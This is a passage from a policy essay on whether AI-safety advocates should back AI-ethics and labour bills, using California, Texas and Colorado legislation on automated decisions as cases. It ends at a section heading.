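One objection is that the artists might settle. If the companies agree to pay royalties, the artists get what they wanted and the training runs continue. People who fear losing their jobs to AI could likewise accept a generous basic income. In the coal case, the developer could plant a tall row of trees between the plant and the village, which would save the view without reducing emissions. So the analogy works only if giving up the project is the developer's cheapest way to satisfy the ally.

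Defenders of the artists' lawsuits say that many creators want the right to refuse the use of their work in training and would not be satisfied with payment. That right would restrict training more than a fee would, but some creators would license their work, and a company that could buy enough of it could continue training. Delaying training might still be worthwhile, but litigation takes years, and people who expect dangerous systems soon doubt that a judgment would arrive in time.

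Some safety advocates also object that such tactics would lose them their access to the AI companies. Their influence has depended partly on talking to people inside, many of whom share their fears, and those people may stop talking to them if they see safety groups funding nuisance lawsuits. Others reply that years of friendly relations have mostly helped the companies grow, and that a company has no reason to make concessions to people who are afraid of annoying it. Both sides have a point, since companies can easily ignore advocates who put no pressure on them, but pressure works better when someone inside the company can act on it.

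The dispute over access matters much less for bills on hiring or insurance. An AI company might resent a safety group that funds a suit against it, but it has little reason to resent one that signs a letter about tenant screening. The coal-plant argument is also weaker here, because a bill that makes an employer test its hiring software doesn't delay any frontier model.

### An alliance of convenience

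Scott Alexander makes the least demanding case for cooperation. The Western democracies fought beside the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany and stayed capitalist, and he thinks safety advocates could likewise work with socialists and unions while keeping their own politics, if the left offers a better deal than Dean Ball and other technology optimists do. He was sceptical of Ball's side because the sponsors of SB 1047 had weakened the bill considerably and its opponents had still fought it just as hard.

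Alexander once assumed that the left would never accept such an alliance. He changed his mind when socialist magazines covered SB 1047 sympathetically. Many on the left had suspected that talk of AI catastrophe was a way to advertise AI companies. Seeing safety advocates fight Google, Meta and OpenAI in Sacramento made that harder to believe.

Under his version, an ethics bill could do nothing about catastrophic risk and still be worth supporting if the ethics camp delivered votes for a frontier bill in return. That makes it the easiest version to apply to real bills, but also the one that fails completely if those votes never come. A safety group considering it would want to know who opposes the ethics camp's bills, whether either camp needs help to pass its own, and what has happened so far when one camp supported the other.

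### How far the opponents overlap

California's recent bills on automated decisions are a fair test. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat, has tried three times to pass a general law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful or unfair unequal treatment by an automated system. Her first bill, AB 331, failed in the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), her second would have required impact assessments and given people the right to know when a tool was being used to judge them and to opt out. It died in 2024 without a vote on the Senate floor. Her third was AB 1018. State Senator Jerry McNerney wrote two bills on automated management at work, SB 7 in 2025 and SB 947 in 2026, which unions call the "No Robo Bosses" bills.

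As the argument predicts, two trade associations that fought SB 1047, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, also opposed AB 1018 and both of McNerney's bills. Advocates from either camp will probably meet the same lobbyists at hearings in Sacramento.

Individual companies are less predictable. Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported SB 1047. After AB 331 failed, Bauer-Kahan worked on its successor, AB 2930, with Microsoft and the business software company Workday, and both endorsed it at first, according to Pluribus News' *Calif. lawmakers push competing AI anti-discrimination measures*. Microsoft's head of state lobbying said the company was "proud to support" the bill, according to an announcement from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan (2024). For the 2025 version, she worked instead with consumer groups, the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and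 TechEquity, which campaigns for tenants and workers affected by technology. This time the tech industry opposed her. A company's position evidently depends on the text and who helped to write it.

The ethics bills also have many opponents with no obvious quarrel with safety advocates. The official list of opponents for AB 1018 in September 2025 has more than eighty names, including the California Medical Association, Kaiser Permanente, the state's credit unions, Los Angeles County, the University of California and the Judicial Council, which runs the courts. A safety group that endorsed AB 1018 would have opposed doctors and county governments as well as tech companies.

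### Does either camp need the other?

Each camp has gotten a bill through the California legislature without much help. SB 1047 passed each chamber by about three to one. SB 7 passed the Senate 28–9 and the Assembly 45–17. Newsom then vetoed both, so the most valuable ally would have been one that could change his mind.

Newsom's reasons make that look doubtful. In 2024 he complained that SB 1047 did not take into account how people used a model. SB 7 was entirely about use. It would have made employers warn workers before introducing an automated system, and barred them from firing or disciplining anyone based solely on its output. Newsom wrote in his veto message, reprinted in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025), that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". He also wanted to see how the state privacy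 agency's forthcoming rules worked first. If his first veto was a request for use-based regulation, it is hard to explain why he rejected such regulation a year later. Perhaps he wanted a narrower version, or perhaps he dislikes most rules that business groups oppose. Either way, combining SB 7 with SB 1047 would not have answered his objections to either bill.

McNerney responded by rewriting the bill as SB 947, which dropped the advance warnings. The June 2026 version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), would require an employer that relied mainly on software to fire or discipline a worker to have a human reviewer investigate independently. If the reviewer failed to corroborate the software's output, the employer could not use it. The worker would get a notice afterwards and could ask for the data. McNerney kept a ban on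 using customer ratings as the main input, though Newsom had singled it out for criticism. Redrafting and union support got the bill to final approval in the Senate, which passed it on 31 August 2026 by nearly three to one (LegiScan, *CA SB947*).

In *Prioritized Interests* (2020), Geoffrey Lorenz compared thousands of bills in the US Congress with records of which organisations had supported them. Committees were more likely to take up a bill when its supporters came from many different industries and causes, and this variety predicted committee action better than the number of supporters or their campaign contributions did. Lorenz argues that committee chairs have time for only a few bills and want ones that can pass, so they treat support from unlikely allies as a sign that a bill can pass. In *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), a study of lobbying over American social policy, Robin Phinney similarly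 argues that advocates for poor people gain influence by working with partners unlike themselves.

These findings help the case for cooperation somewhat less than they first appear to. Getting a committee's attention is an early step, and most of the bills in this section failed later. The research is also observational, so varied groups may be joining bills that already look likely to pass. And two sets of advocacy organisations, both fighting the Chamber of Commerce, may not look very varied to a legislator. AB 1018 already had the support of more than fifty groups, including nurses' and teachers' unions, firefighters, privacy campaigners, fair-housing lawyers and musicians, but it lacked employers. Senators would probably have learned more from one hospital chain changing sides than from another non-profit joining. Even business support doesn't guarantee that a bill will pass, since AB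 2930 had Microsoft's and also failed.

Many ethics bills also fail because of their cost. In 2025 and 2026 the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, which considers what a bill would cost the state, held back bills on workplace surveillance, notices about AI at work and the use of workers' data. An expert on engineered pathogens has no special knowledge to offer the committee on costs such as a county's software budget.

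A safety group's support should count for more when legislators are unsure whether a technical rule is feasible. Industry witnesses often say that an outside auditor can't test a given system, and the group's researchers could tell a committee whether that is true. The Chamber of Commerce told senators that AB 1018's audits would create a costly cottage industry with no standards of care. People who have spent years designing tests for frontier models could have given a useful answer.

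### Whose names are on the lists

When a California committee considers a bill, its staff publish an analysis that lists the organisations formally for and against it. These lists show what positions safety groups have publicly taken on ethics bills. Two of SB 1047's sponsors were safety groups, Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. For SB 53, the 2025 frontier bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection names Encode Justice again and a newer group, the Secure AI Project. The table shows whether any of these three groups registered support for the ethics and labour bills. It also includes Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that co-sponsored SB 1047.

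| Bill | Date of list | The three safety groups | Economic Security California Action | What happened to the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1018 | July and September 2025 | None listed | Supported | Failed to pass the Senate |
| SB 7 | October 2025 | None listed | Not listed | Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 947 | 10 June 2026 | None listed | Not listed | Legislature approved it in August 2026 |

A missing name doesn't mean opposition, and none of the three groups appears among the opponents. They may have had no spare staff or have helped in ways that leave no public record, and a group could have joined SB 947's supporters after the June hearing. But registering support is the easiest way for a lobbying organisation to back a bill, and these groups had not done so by then.

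That makes it hard to test the claim that ethics advocates return support, since they had received so little. In the other direction, SEIU backed SB 1047 in 2024. When its California branch co-sponsored AB 1018 a year later, neither of the safety groups that had sponsored SB 1047 joined the long list of supporters in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), though Economic Security California Action did. Scott Wiener, SB 1047's author, voted for AB 1018 in committee and for SB 7 on the Senate floor, but this was probably not a returned favour, since nearly every other Democrat who voted did the same.

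Nobody had broken a promise. SEIU had its own reasons for wanting rules on AI, and there is no sign that it asked for anything in exchange. Still, a union lobbyist could fairly say of these two years that labour gave its support first and got nothing back. That is awkward for anyone who takes Alexander's bargain seriously, because a small group's main contribution to an alliance of convenience is its reputation for returning favours.

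The ethics camp is also divided, so it can't return a favour as a single party. Unions supported SB 1047, but others in the camp resented the attention it got. The day after the veto, Ayrapetyan (2024), in *Time for California to Act on Algorithmic Discrimination*, complained that other AI bills, such as those on training data and election deepfakes, had "flown under the radar" while the press followed SB 1047. She is a fellow at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, and had testified in favour of AB 2930. She described the harms SB 1047 addressed as hypothetical future ones, and cited critics who thought existential risk an illusion. She pointed out that the systems that decide who gets a job or a mortgage already hurt people.

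Her complaint was partly about legislators' choices. AB 2013, a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, had originally covered automated decision systems too. Legislators removed that part, and the rest passed both chambers unanimously. If safety groups had lobbied for the original version, they might have earned some goodwill from people like Ayrapetyan. She still might not have written in support of SB 1047, since she seems to have thought that its critics had a point. An endorsement can make an ally more willing to help, but it can't make her believe in a risk she considers speculative. The most a safety group could expect from her is the kind of support the actors gave SB 1047, and the group would probably have to ask for it before endorsing her bill, in a trade that could still fail.

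### What an endorsement costs

AB 1018 also shows why backing a flawed ethics bill may demand more of a safety group than its signature. State and local bodies produced alarming cost estimates. Local agencies might have had to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and the courts estimated costs on the same scale for themselves. The University of California's health system expected to spend $42 million at the start and about $24 million a year after that. The State Water Board warned that the definition of an automated decision system was vague enough to include Excel workbooks.

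Some of these figures are doubtful. CalMatters (2025) reported that the state's Department of Technology had concluded that no state agency used high-risk automated systems, which is hard to reconcile with hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs. The prisons department told legislators that it used no automated decision systems, then listed several scoring tools it uses to assess prisoners and parolees, which the bill might cover. Agencies facing new duties have reason both to overestimate costs and to deny that they use risky systems. But a safety group that signed a letter for AB 1018 would have had to decide which of these claims it believed, or admit when a senator asked that it hadn't examined them.

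The text may also change after the group has signed. In July 2025 Bauer-Kahan agreed to drop people's right to opt out of automated decisions and to remove audits for the organisations using the software. She also postponed audits of developers until 2030, and the exemption for generative AI followed. A safety group that had endorsed the bill in the spring because it wanted a market for independent auditors would have lost most of its reason for doing so by September. It could have withdrawn, but withdrawing from an ally's bill in its final week harms the relationship more than never signing. Bauer-Kahan paused the bill in September. The *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) from her office quotes TechEquity's Samantha Gordon, who said that the "massive industry opposition" only showed how important it was to pass the bill. The California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill, records in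 its *Bill Tracker* that the bill failed to pass the Senate before the session ended.

Supporting an ethics bill can mean taking sides among ethics advocates. In 2025 State Senator Steve Padilla proposed SB 420, a rival bill against algorithmic discrimination that was narrower and sometimes let companies fix a violation without paying a penalty. TechEquity, Consumer Reports and the Electronic Privacy Information Center opposed it unless he amended it, because they thought it would exempt many high-risk tools. A safety group might have mistaken SB 420 for the same cause and endorsed it to please ethics advocates, which would have annoyed the ones it most needed.

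Besides possible damage to their reputation among the other people they need to persuade, some safety advocates worry about self-censorship. A group that depends on allies may gradually begin to avoid saying things the allies find strange, and much of what safety advocates believe sounds strange. But safety advocates can also learn from allies. Civil rights lawyers, for example, have watched companies comply with audit laws on paper while changing nothing, and their experience could help a safety group draft its own audit rule. Both effects are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured either, and they would differ a lot between a one-page letter and a permanent coalition.

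A bill like SB 947 is the easiest kind for a safety group to back. It concerns one kind of decision and would require one main safeguard, that a person checks before a worker loses her job. A safety group can read it in an afternoon. McNerney even argued for it in terms that many safety advocates use, saying that "AI must remain a tool controlled by humans". The similarity is only in the wording, since a manager reviewing a dismissal has little in common with an engineer trying to keep control of a powerful model. But a safety group could have backed the bill simply because its members thought the safeguard was fair. With a letter and perhaps a few minutes at a hearing, they could have returned some of the unions' help from 2024.

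## The case against endorsing bills judged harmful

SB 947 was easy to judge because it was short and its main safeguard was hard to object to. Ethics advocates also ask for help with much broader bills, which some safety advocates believe would do damage. These safety advocates usually give several reasons at once for refusing to back a bill, though the reasons justify different responses. They say that the bill does nothing about catastrophic risk, that it would burden people who use AI for ordinary work, and that anyone who backs it anyway must just want to hurt the AI industry.

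A bill that does nothing about catastrophic risk may still do a lot of good. A safety group that finds it irrelevant has reason to spend its time elsewhere, but not to testify against it. The arguments for backing an ally's bill apply mainly to bills like this.

When a safety group endorses a harmful bill as a favour, the harm falls on other people. Suppose a rule leads a rural clinic to give up software that was catching early cancers, because nobody there has time to write the required reports. A safety group that signed a letter supporting the rule would bear some responsibility for that, whatever it got in return. This objection can justify opposing a bill, but it depends on the bill's effects, which are often hard to determine.

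A group's motive can be objectionable even when the bill is harmless. A safety group might think a hiring bill would hardly help applicants, but welcome it because the paperwork would drive customers away from AI companies. If the group told a committee that the bill protects applicants, it would be misleading the committee even if the bill turned out well. Saying openly that it wants businesses to adopt AI more slowly would be honest, but the bill would still burden employers and applicants.

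After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter, thezvi, that safety advocates must not back "a destructive bill exactly because it is destructive". He would accept some rules he dislikes as part of a compromise, but he objects to treating the damage as a benefit. Opponents of SB 1047 had accused its supporters of wanting to wreck the industry. He considered this a lie and didn't want safety advocates to make it true.

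### Why a rule on uses may come too late

Mowshowitz begins his case against use-based regulation by arguing that the most capable models are so general that people can quickly turn them to almost any task. A developer therefore can't know in advance what people will do with its model. It can block some requests while the model runs on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights, it can't control how people use the model.

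Once a model is released, lawmakers can only threaten to punish misuse. That won't deter a terrorist, and Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could enforce the law against future systems that act on their own and are smarter than people. Nor can anyone take back a model that has escaped or that thousands of people have downloaded. He concludes that only the developer can prevent a catastrophe without massive intrusion into everyone else's affairs, and that it has to act before release. He applied the same test to AB 2013, the California law on training data. It requires developers to publish their summaries when they release a system, and he noted that most of the damage from a truly dangerous model would typically be done by then.

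Many opponents of SB 1047 held that "safety is not a model property", a slogan from an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from phishing, so Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences placed where that context is available, such as in email filters. Their argument is convincing for fraud. It is less convincing for engineered pathogens, where expert instructions may be most of what an attacker lacks, although companies that make DNA to order can still screen orders. Some dangers therefore call for regulating models themselves rather than how people use them.

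Discrimination in hiring is a harm that comes from how AI is used. A scoring program harms nobody until an employer uses it to reject people, so a regulator who examined only the model might miss the problem. Mowshowitz calls such harms mostly "mundane" and thinks society can deal with them over time. An ethics advocate would reply that improving the rules later won't make up for the treatment a patient was refused this year.

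His argument was aimed at Newsom, who seemed to want rules on uses instead of rules on models. If a hiring bill leaves room for a separate frontier bill, the argument shows only that the hiring bill doesn't help with catastrophe. It would be a stronger objection if passing ethics bills made legislators less willing to regulate AI again. Mowshowitz feared something similar, that other groups would write the laws and leave out existential risk altogether. That hasn't happened in California so far, since Newsom signed SB 53, a frontier bill, the year after the veto.

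### How ordinary uses come to need paperwork

Ball objects to these bills because of the damage he thinks they would do. Legislators who want to regulate only important decisions have to list them, and in *What Comes After SB 1047?* he argues that they can't stop adding to the list. His example is "critical infrastructure", a term that sounds narrow but that American policymakers have stretched to cover banks, casinos and ballparks. He expects them to stretch "high stakes" in the same way until it covers nearly everything valuable.

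Legislators can easily add another form or assessment, because businesses do the work and nobody sees the useful things they don't try as a result. General-purpose AI adds to the paperwork, since one chatbot may have hundreds of uses in a single company and each could need its own report. Ball says this has already begun in California, where an executive order from Newsom requires companies seeking state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI.

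Mowshowitz agrees with most of this. He predicts that the duties would be vague and keep growing in number, and that they would often require a particular result, where SB 1047 had asked only for reasonable care. They would also fall hardest on the small companies and academics whom SB 1047 exempted. He would be willing to discuss such burdens if the rules greatly reduced existential risk, but he thinks they would not reduce it.

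Texas and Colorado both considered bills of the kind that worried the two men. The sponsors, Giovanni Capriglione in Texas and Robert Rodriguez in Colorado, worked with legislators from other states on similar proposals, so the bills use much of the same vocabulary.

### Texas, from HB 1709 to HB 149

Capriglione, a Republican, circulated a draft of the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act in October 2024. Ball reviewed it in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The draft covered 15 kinds of "consequential decisions", including decisions about food, water, transport and elections. A business that used AI as a substantial factor in one of these decisions would have to write an impact assessment for each use, and rewrite it twice a year and whenever the developer substantially changed the model. Small businesses were exempt.

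The draft also banned systems "capable of inferring" a person's emotions without their consent. Any modern chatbot can infer from a message that its writer is angry. Ball concluded that the draft had probably accidentally outlawed OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model, and perhaps all language models.

A safety advocate who wanted to halt frontier development might have been tempted to endorse the draft and keep quiet about that clause. Mowshowitz's warning applies best to this case. The advocate would have been relying on a drafting error that the sponsor would presumably have corrected if told about it, and the ban would have taken useful software away from millions of Texans without any public debate.

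By January 2025 the bill, now numbered HB 1709, listed fewer kinds of decision, 13 in all. In a second essay in Hyperdimensional, Ball credits it with some improvements. Individuals could no longer sue under it, and it now defined a "substantial factor" as an AI output that the decision-maker considers, that is likely to change the outcome, and that weighs more heavily than any other factor. But fines for most violations had risen tenfold, to between $50,000 and $100,000 each.

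To show how much the bill still covered, Ball imagined an employer filling one job and using AI to write the job description, place advertisements, keep bots off the application page, filter applicants, schedule interviews, extract facts from résumés and set the salary. He thought each of these seven uses would probably need its own assessment, and that an employer who wrote none of them could face fines of $350,000 to $1.4 million.

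The definition doesn't support all seven. Software that filters out most applicants plainly qualifies, and software that sets the salary probably does. But an employer doesn't weigh a scheduling tool against a candidate's experience, and it would be odd to call the wording of a job description the heaviest factor in whether someone got the job. Ball could answer that the bill doesn't limit "decision" to the final choice, and that deciding who sees an advertisement affects who can apply. A stronger reply is that a company lawyer facing a $100,000 fine will order an assessment whenever it's unclear whether the bill requires one. Vague wording can therefore create paperwork even where a court would eventually say that none was needed.

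The bill then changed almost completely. Governor Greg Abbott signed its replacement, HB 149, in June 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It has no list of consequential decisions and doesn't require private businesses to write impact assessments. It forbids people to develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and showing that a system disadvantages a protected group (a "disparate impact") is not enough to prove that intent. The attorney general enforces the law and must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

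Ball had pointed out that assessments make sense only if the law covers unintended discrimination, since it is useless to report "I am not intentionally discriminating against people". The Texas legislature dropped both the assessments and the coverage of unintended discrimination. That removed nearly all of the burden he complained about, but also nearly all of the protection, because a hiring tool that rejects older applicants without anyone intending it doesn't violate HB 149.

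### Colorado's SB 24-205

Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader in the state Senate, introduced Colorado's bill on 10 April 2024, and the legislature passed it four weeks later, on 8 May. It covered decisions in eight areas, which the National Law Review lists as education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

Developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a court would presume that a deployer had done so if it:

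- ran a risk management programme and completed an impact assessment;
- reviewed each system every year for discrimination;
- told people when the system would play a substantial part in a decision about them;
- let them correct wrong data and appeal to a human being where feasible;
- published a summary of the systems it used;
- told the attorney general within 90 days if it discovered that a system had discriminated.

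Developers had to give deployers the information needed for these assessments and report discrimination risks they discovered. Insurers and banks subject to comparable rules were exempt, and only the attorney general could enforce the act.

None of this would have made a catastrophe less likely, so Mowshowitz's objection about irrelevance is right. But his prediction about absolute demands did not come true, because Colorado and Texas both chose the same "reasonable care" standard as SB 1047. Colorado also gave a defence in court to companies that found and corrected their violations and followed a recognised risk framework.

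Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI bill on 17 May "with reservations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024), and asked for amendments before it took effect in February 2026. His letter called it a "complex compliance regime", Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* reported. Small businesses, schools and hospitals feared they would have to pay for bias caused by someone else's open-source software, according to Colorado Politics' *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (2026).

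Legislators failed to agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session that August they postponed the law to 30 June 2026 (DLA Piper's *Colorado*). A working group appointed by Polis then spent months on a replacement and published a draft in March 2026. Meanwhile, Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over the 2024 law. In late April, with both sides' consent, a federal judge blocked the state from enforcing it for 14 days (Colorado Politics' *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence*, 2026).

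Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, so the original act never took effect. Rodriguez told CBS News (2026) that his first law "was pretty aggressive." The replacement passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, compared with 23–11 and 41–22 when the original first passed.

The replacement covers tools that process personal data and "materially influence" a decision about someone. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a business must notify people when it uses such a tool on them and, if the decision goes against them, explain it plainly within 30 days. People can also correct false data and ask a human to reconsider. The replacement drops the duty of care, the risk programme, the annual assessment and the duty to report discrimination, as Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) sets out.

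At the end of October 2026, even this version was unsettled. Its duties were due to begin on 1 January 2027, but a federal court had temporarily barred the attorney general from enforcing it, under an agreement between the parties to xAI's suit. He had proposed rules, and business groups were asking him to revisit them because they left little time to comply and might conflict with other laws (Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*).

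| Text | Kinds of decision covered | Must a business assess its tool for bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205, signed May 2024 | 8 | Yes, every year |
| Texas draft, October 2024 | 15 | Yes, twice a year |
| Texas HB 1709, as filed | 13 | Yes, every year |
| Texas HB 149, signed June 2025 | No list | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189, signed May 2026 | 7 | No |

Ball was right about how these lists grow, since the Texas drafters nearly doubled Colorado's list within five months. But if he thought nothing would stop them, he was mistaken, because business opposition in both states cut the list back before any company had to write an assessment.

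Colorado also showed that legislators can write a law that leaves ordinary uses alone. The new statute excludes AI that drafts, summarises or translates text for a person to review, chatbots that answer questions without helping to decide anything about an individual, advertising tools and basic spreadsheets, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado's Repeal And Replacement*. That would exempt much of Ball's imaginary hiring process. But legislators could have added these exclusions and kept the annual test for software that filters applicants. Because they also weakened the law's duties, Colorado doesn't show how a narrow law with a real testing requirement would work.

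### What compliance would cost

Nobody can measure what SB 24-205 cost, because no business ever had to comply with it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Polis to veto the bill, arguing in part that legislators had rushed it through without adequately assessing its effects. One large technology company that later left Colorado mentioned the law among its concerns, but this is weak evidence because companies rarely move for one reason and have an interest in blaming regulation.

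The best-known estimates of compliance costs come from a study of the EU's AI Act by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. The European Commission, which had proposed the Act, paid for the study. *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation*, an essay against the state bills from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gives the study's results as normally 5 to 15 per cent of a company's AI spending and at most 17 per cent. For an employer that spends $200,000 on a screening tool, the normal range would be $10,000 to $30,000.

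The essay treats these percentages as a conservative guide to the American bills, because the researchers did their work before ChatGPT, when most AI tools had one purpose, and a general chatbot would need many more assessments. But the 17 per cent figure is for a company with none of the required quality controls, and the researchers later objected when critics applied it to all AI spending, because the costly duties cover only high-risk systems. The estimate, which is also for a different law, suggests that assessments are a real but not ruinous expense for a business. It can't show whether Colorado's were worth having.

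The estimates for California's AB 1018 were larger, but they came from the agencies and hospitals that would have had to pay. Ball's figure of $1.4 million is a fine for ignoring the law, so it doesn't measure the cost of obeying it.

Some of the harm wouldn't show up in a compliance budget. The R Street essay predicts that companies would stop employees from experimenting with AI and stick to one approved plan. They might also monitor what staff do on their computers to enforce the rules, which would be awkward for ethics advocates who had championed the law. The essay offers no data on how often this happens. A safety group that wanted to rely on the prediction would need evidence from companies under similar laws, such as employers in New York City.

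### The ethics camp's answer

Ethics advocates can point to people whom automated systems have already harmed. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software used each patient's predicted cost to estimate how sick they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, so the software rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those chosen for extra care from about 18 per cent to 47 per cent.

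Amazon trained a recruiting tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon abandoned it and said that its recruiters had never used it to evaluate candidates. In SecurityWeek's *First Major Attempts to Regulate AI Face Headwinds From All Sides*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, argues that one should expect such results unless designers deliberately act to prevent them. The same article cites a federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission estimate that as many as 83 per cent of employers use algorithms in hiring.

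Critics reply that discrimination is already illegal. The R Street essay quotes Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who said in 2023 that "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books". The essay compares the new bills to punishing a library for a book that a bigot borrowed. In one case that supports the critics, the EEOC used existing age-discrimination law to sue iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, over software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company paid $365,000 to settle in 2023.

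But iTutorGroup's software applied an explicit age limit, and the company was caught because one rejected applicant applied again with a later birth date and got an interview. The hospital software didn't use race. Patients couldn't know that it had passed them over, and the researchers found the problem only because they had a large hospital's records. Someone who sues over a disparate impact needs figures for the whole group, and the employer or hospital usually holds those figures.

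It is also unclear when existing law applies to the company that wrote the software. Employment law mainly binds employers, but in 2024 a federal judge let Derek Mobley, a rejected applicant, proceed with a lawsuit against Workday on the theory that the company had acted as an agent of the employers who used its tools. Colorado's act would have imposed a duty directly on developers.

Federal enforcement has also weakened since Khan spoke. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Private lawsuits and state laws remain, but they were supposed to be a backup to federal enforcement. The library comparison also fails, because ranking software, unlike a library book, ranks job applicants, and a vendor that sells it to a thousand employers can repeat the same mistake at all of them.

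Impact assessments are meant to expose such mistakes before anyone gets hurt. They describe what the system contributes to the decision, what data it uses, how it might discriminate and what the company has done about that. If a hospital had needed to write down that its software used predicted cost as a stand-in for illness, someone might have asked whether cost tracked illness in every group of patients. Amazon's engineers found their tool's bias by examining it. But an assessment helps only if the person writing it looks for problems, and a company that finds them has good reasons to understate them.

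### Opponents who wanted a stronger bill

Colorado's unions distrusted the assessments for that reason. Under the 2024 bill, companies would keep the reports in their own files and tell the attorney general if they found discrimination. No government body or outside auditor would test anything, and workers couldn't sue under the act. Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's labour federation, told reporters that the bill would give huge companies "an extra boot to push down on a worker or consumer".

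Ball had noticed something similar in the Texas draft, under which employers would write long reports mostly for their own files. He wanted to drop the reports, while the unions wanted an outsider to check them and victims to be able to sue.

FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a record of who lobbied on the bill, shows that the ethics camp was divided. Consumer Reports supported the bill, while the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado asked for amendments. The AFL-CIO registered its opposition on 12 April, switched to seeking amendments on 4 May, and was only monitoring the bill by 6 May. A safety group that endorsed the bill in April to please the ethics camp would have been working against the state's largest labour organisation.

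By 2026 the groups had swapped positions. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) shows that at a Senate hearing in May, the ACLU of Colorado, a disability coalition and the teachers' union supported the replacement bill, along with the state's technology association. Consumer Reports now wanted amendments, as did a communications workers' local, a Boulder labour council and the research institute Data & Society. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the new text removed important safety and testing requirements.

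A safety group that thinks a bill's assessments are expensive and useless can join the unions in asking for better ones, without testifying beside the Chamber of Commerce. As with California's SB 420, it should also check which ethics groups want the bill before assuming that an endorsement will win allies.

### When a safety group is unsure

Few safety groups could confidently say whether SB 24-205 would have done more harm than good. They would have had to guess how the attorney general would read "substantial factor", how many small firms would give up useful software, and how many biased tools the assessments would catch. Nobody had good data on any of these questions in April 2024, and that is still true.

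A group that has no way to improve on its guess can reasonably stay silent, but silence is less reasonable for a group that understands testing and has a clear view of a single clause. That group can tell the sponsor what is wrong with the clause without joining the argument over the whole bill, which would have taken one email in the case of the Texas ban on inferring emotions.

An unconditional endorsement is hard to defend when a group has real doubts about a bill. Legislators will take a letter from AI researchers as a sign that people who understand the technology think the bill is workable. If the researchers haven't checked that it is, they mislead legislators, even if every sentence in the letter is true. The group would also use up the technical credibility that made its support valuable.

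Conditional support avoids this if the group names its conditions. Colorado lets lobbyists register as "amending", which means they want changes. In 2024 the ACLU of Colorado, a teachers' federation, Google, Microsoft and the hospital association all did so. A legislator can learn almost nothing from the label alone, since some of these organisations wanted a tougher bill and others a weaker one. A safety group would have to write that it supports the goal, list two or three changes, and say whether it will endorse the bill if legislators make them.

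For a bill like SB 24-205, the most useful change would be to limit assessments to software that scores, ranks or rejects people. The 2026 law's exclusions did roughly this, but the group would keep the testing. The group could then replace part of the written report with a measurement, such as the ratio of selection rates in New York's bias audits, and require a new assessment when the results shift by a set amount. HB 1709 would have required new paperwork whenever a developer substantially modified a model, which Ball thought happened almost monthly with frontier models. A trigger based on measured results would spare employers most of that paperwork and still catch an update that made the tool worse.

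The group might also ask for an outside tester, as the unions would like, and for an independent study of costs and benefits after three years. The state should pay for the study, because any figure from industry or the bill's sponsors would start another argument about its funding. Business groups would still object to the testing. But ethics advocates would have a technical ally on the part of the bill they most needed to defend, and the safety group could sign the letter without claiming to know more than it did.

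## When to put both camps' demands in one bill

A safety group that signs a letter for an ethics bill earns goodwill, but nobody has to return the favor. To get a firmer commitment, the group has to bargain. In what political scientists call logrolling, each party gives way on a proposal that matters less to it in order to win one that matters more. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, a review of research since the 1960s, distinguish explicit trades, in which a vote on one bill is given in exchange for a vote on another, from bundling, in which both proposals pass or fail together in one bill. An endorsement trade is an explicit trade, and a combined bill is a bundle. SB 1047 became a small bundle when CalCompute was added to it, after what Scott Alexander calls "some kind of deal" in Astral Codex Ten.

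### Why a package is safer than a promise

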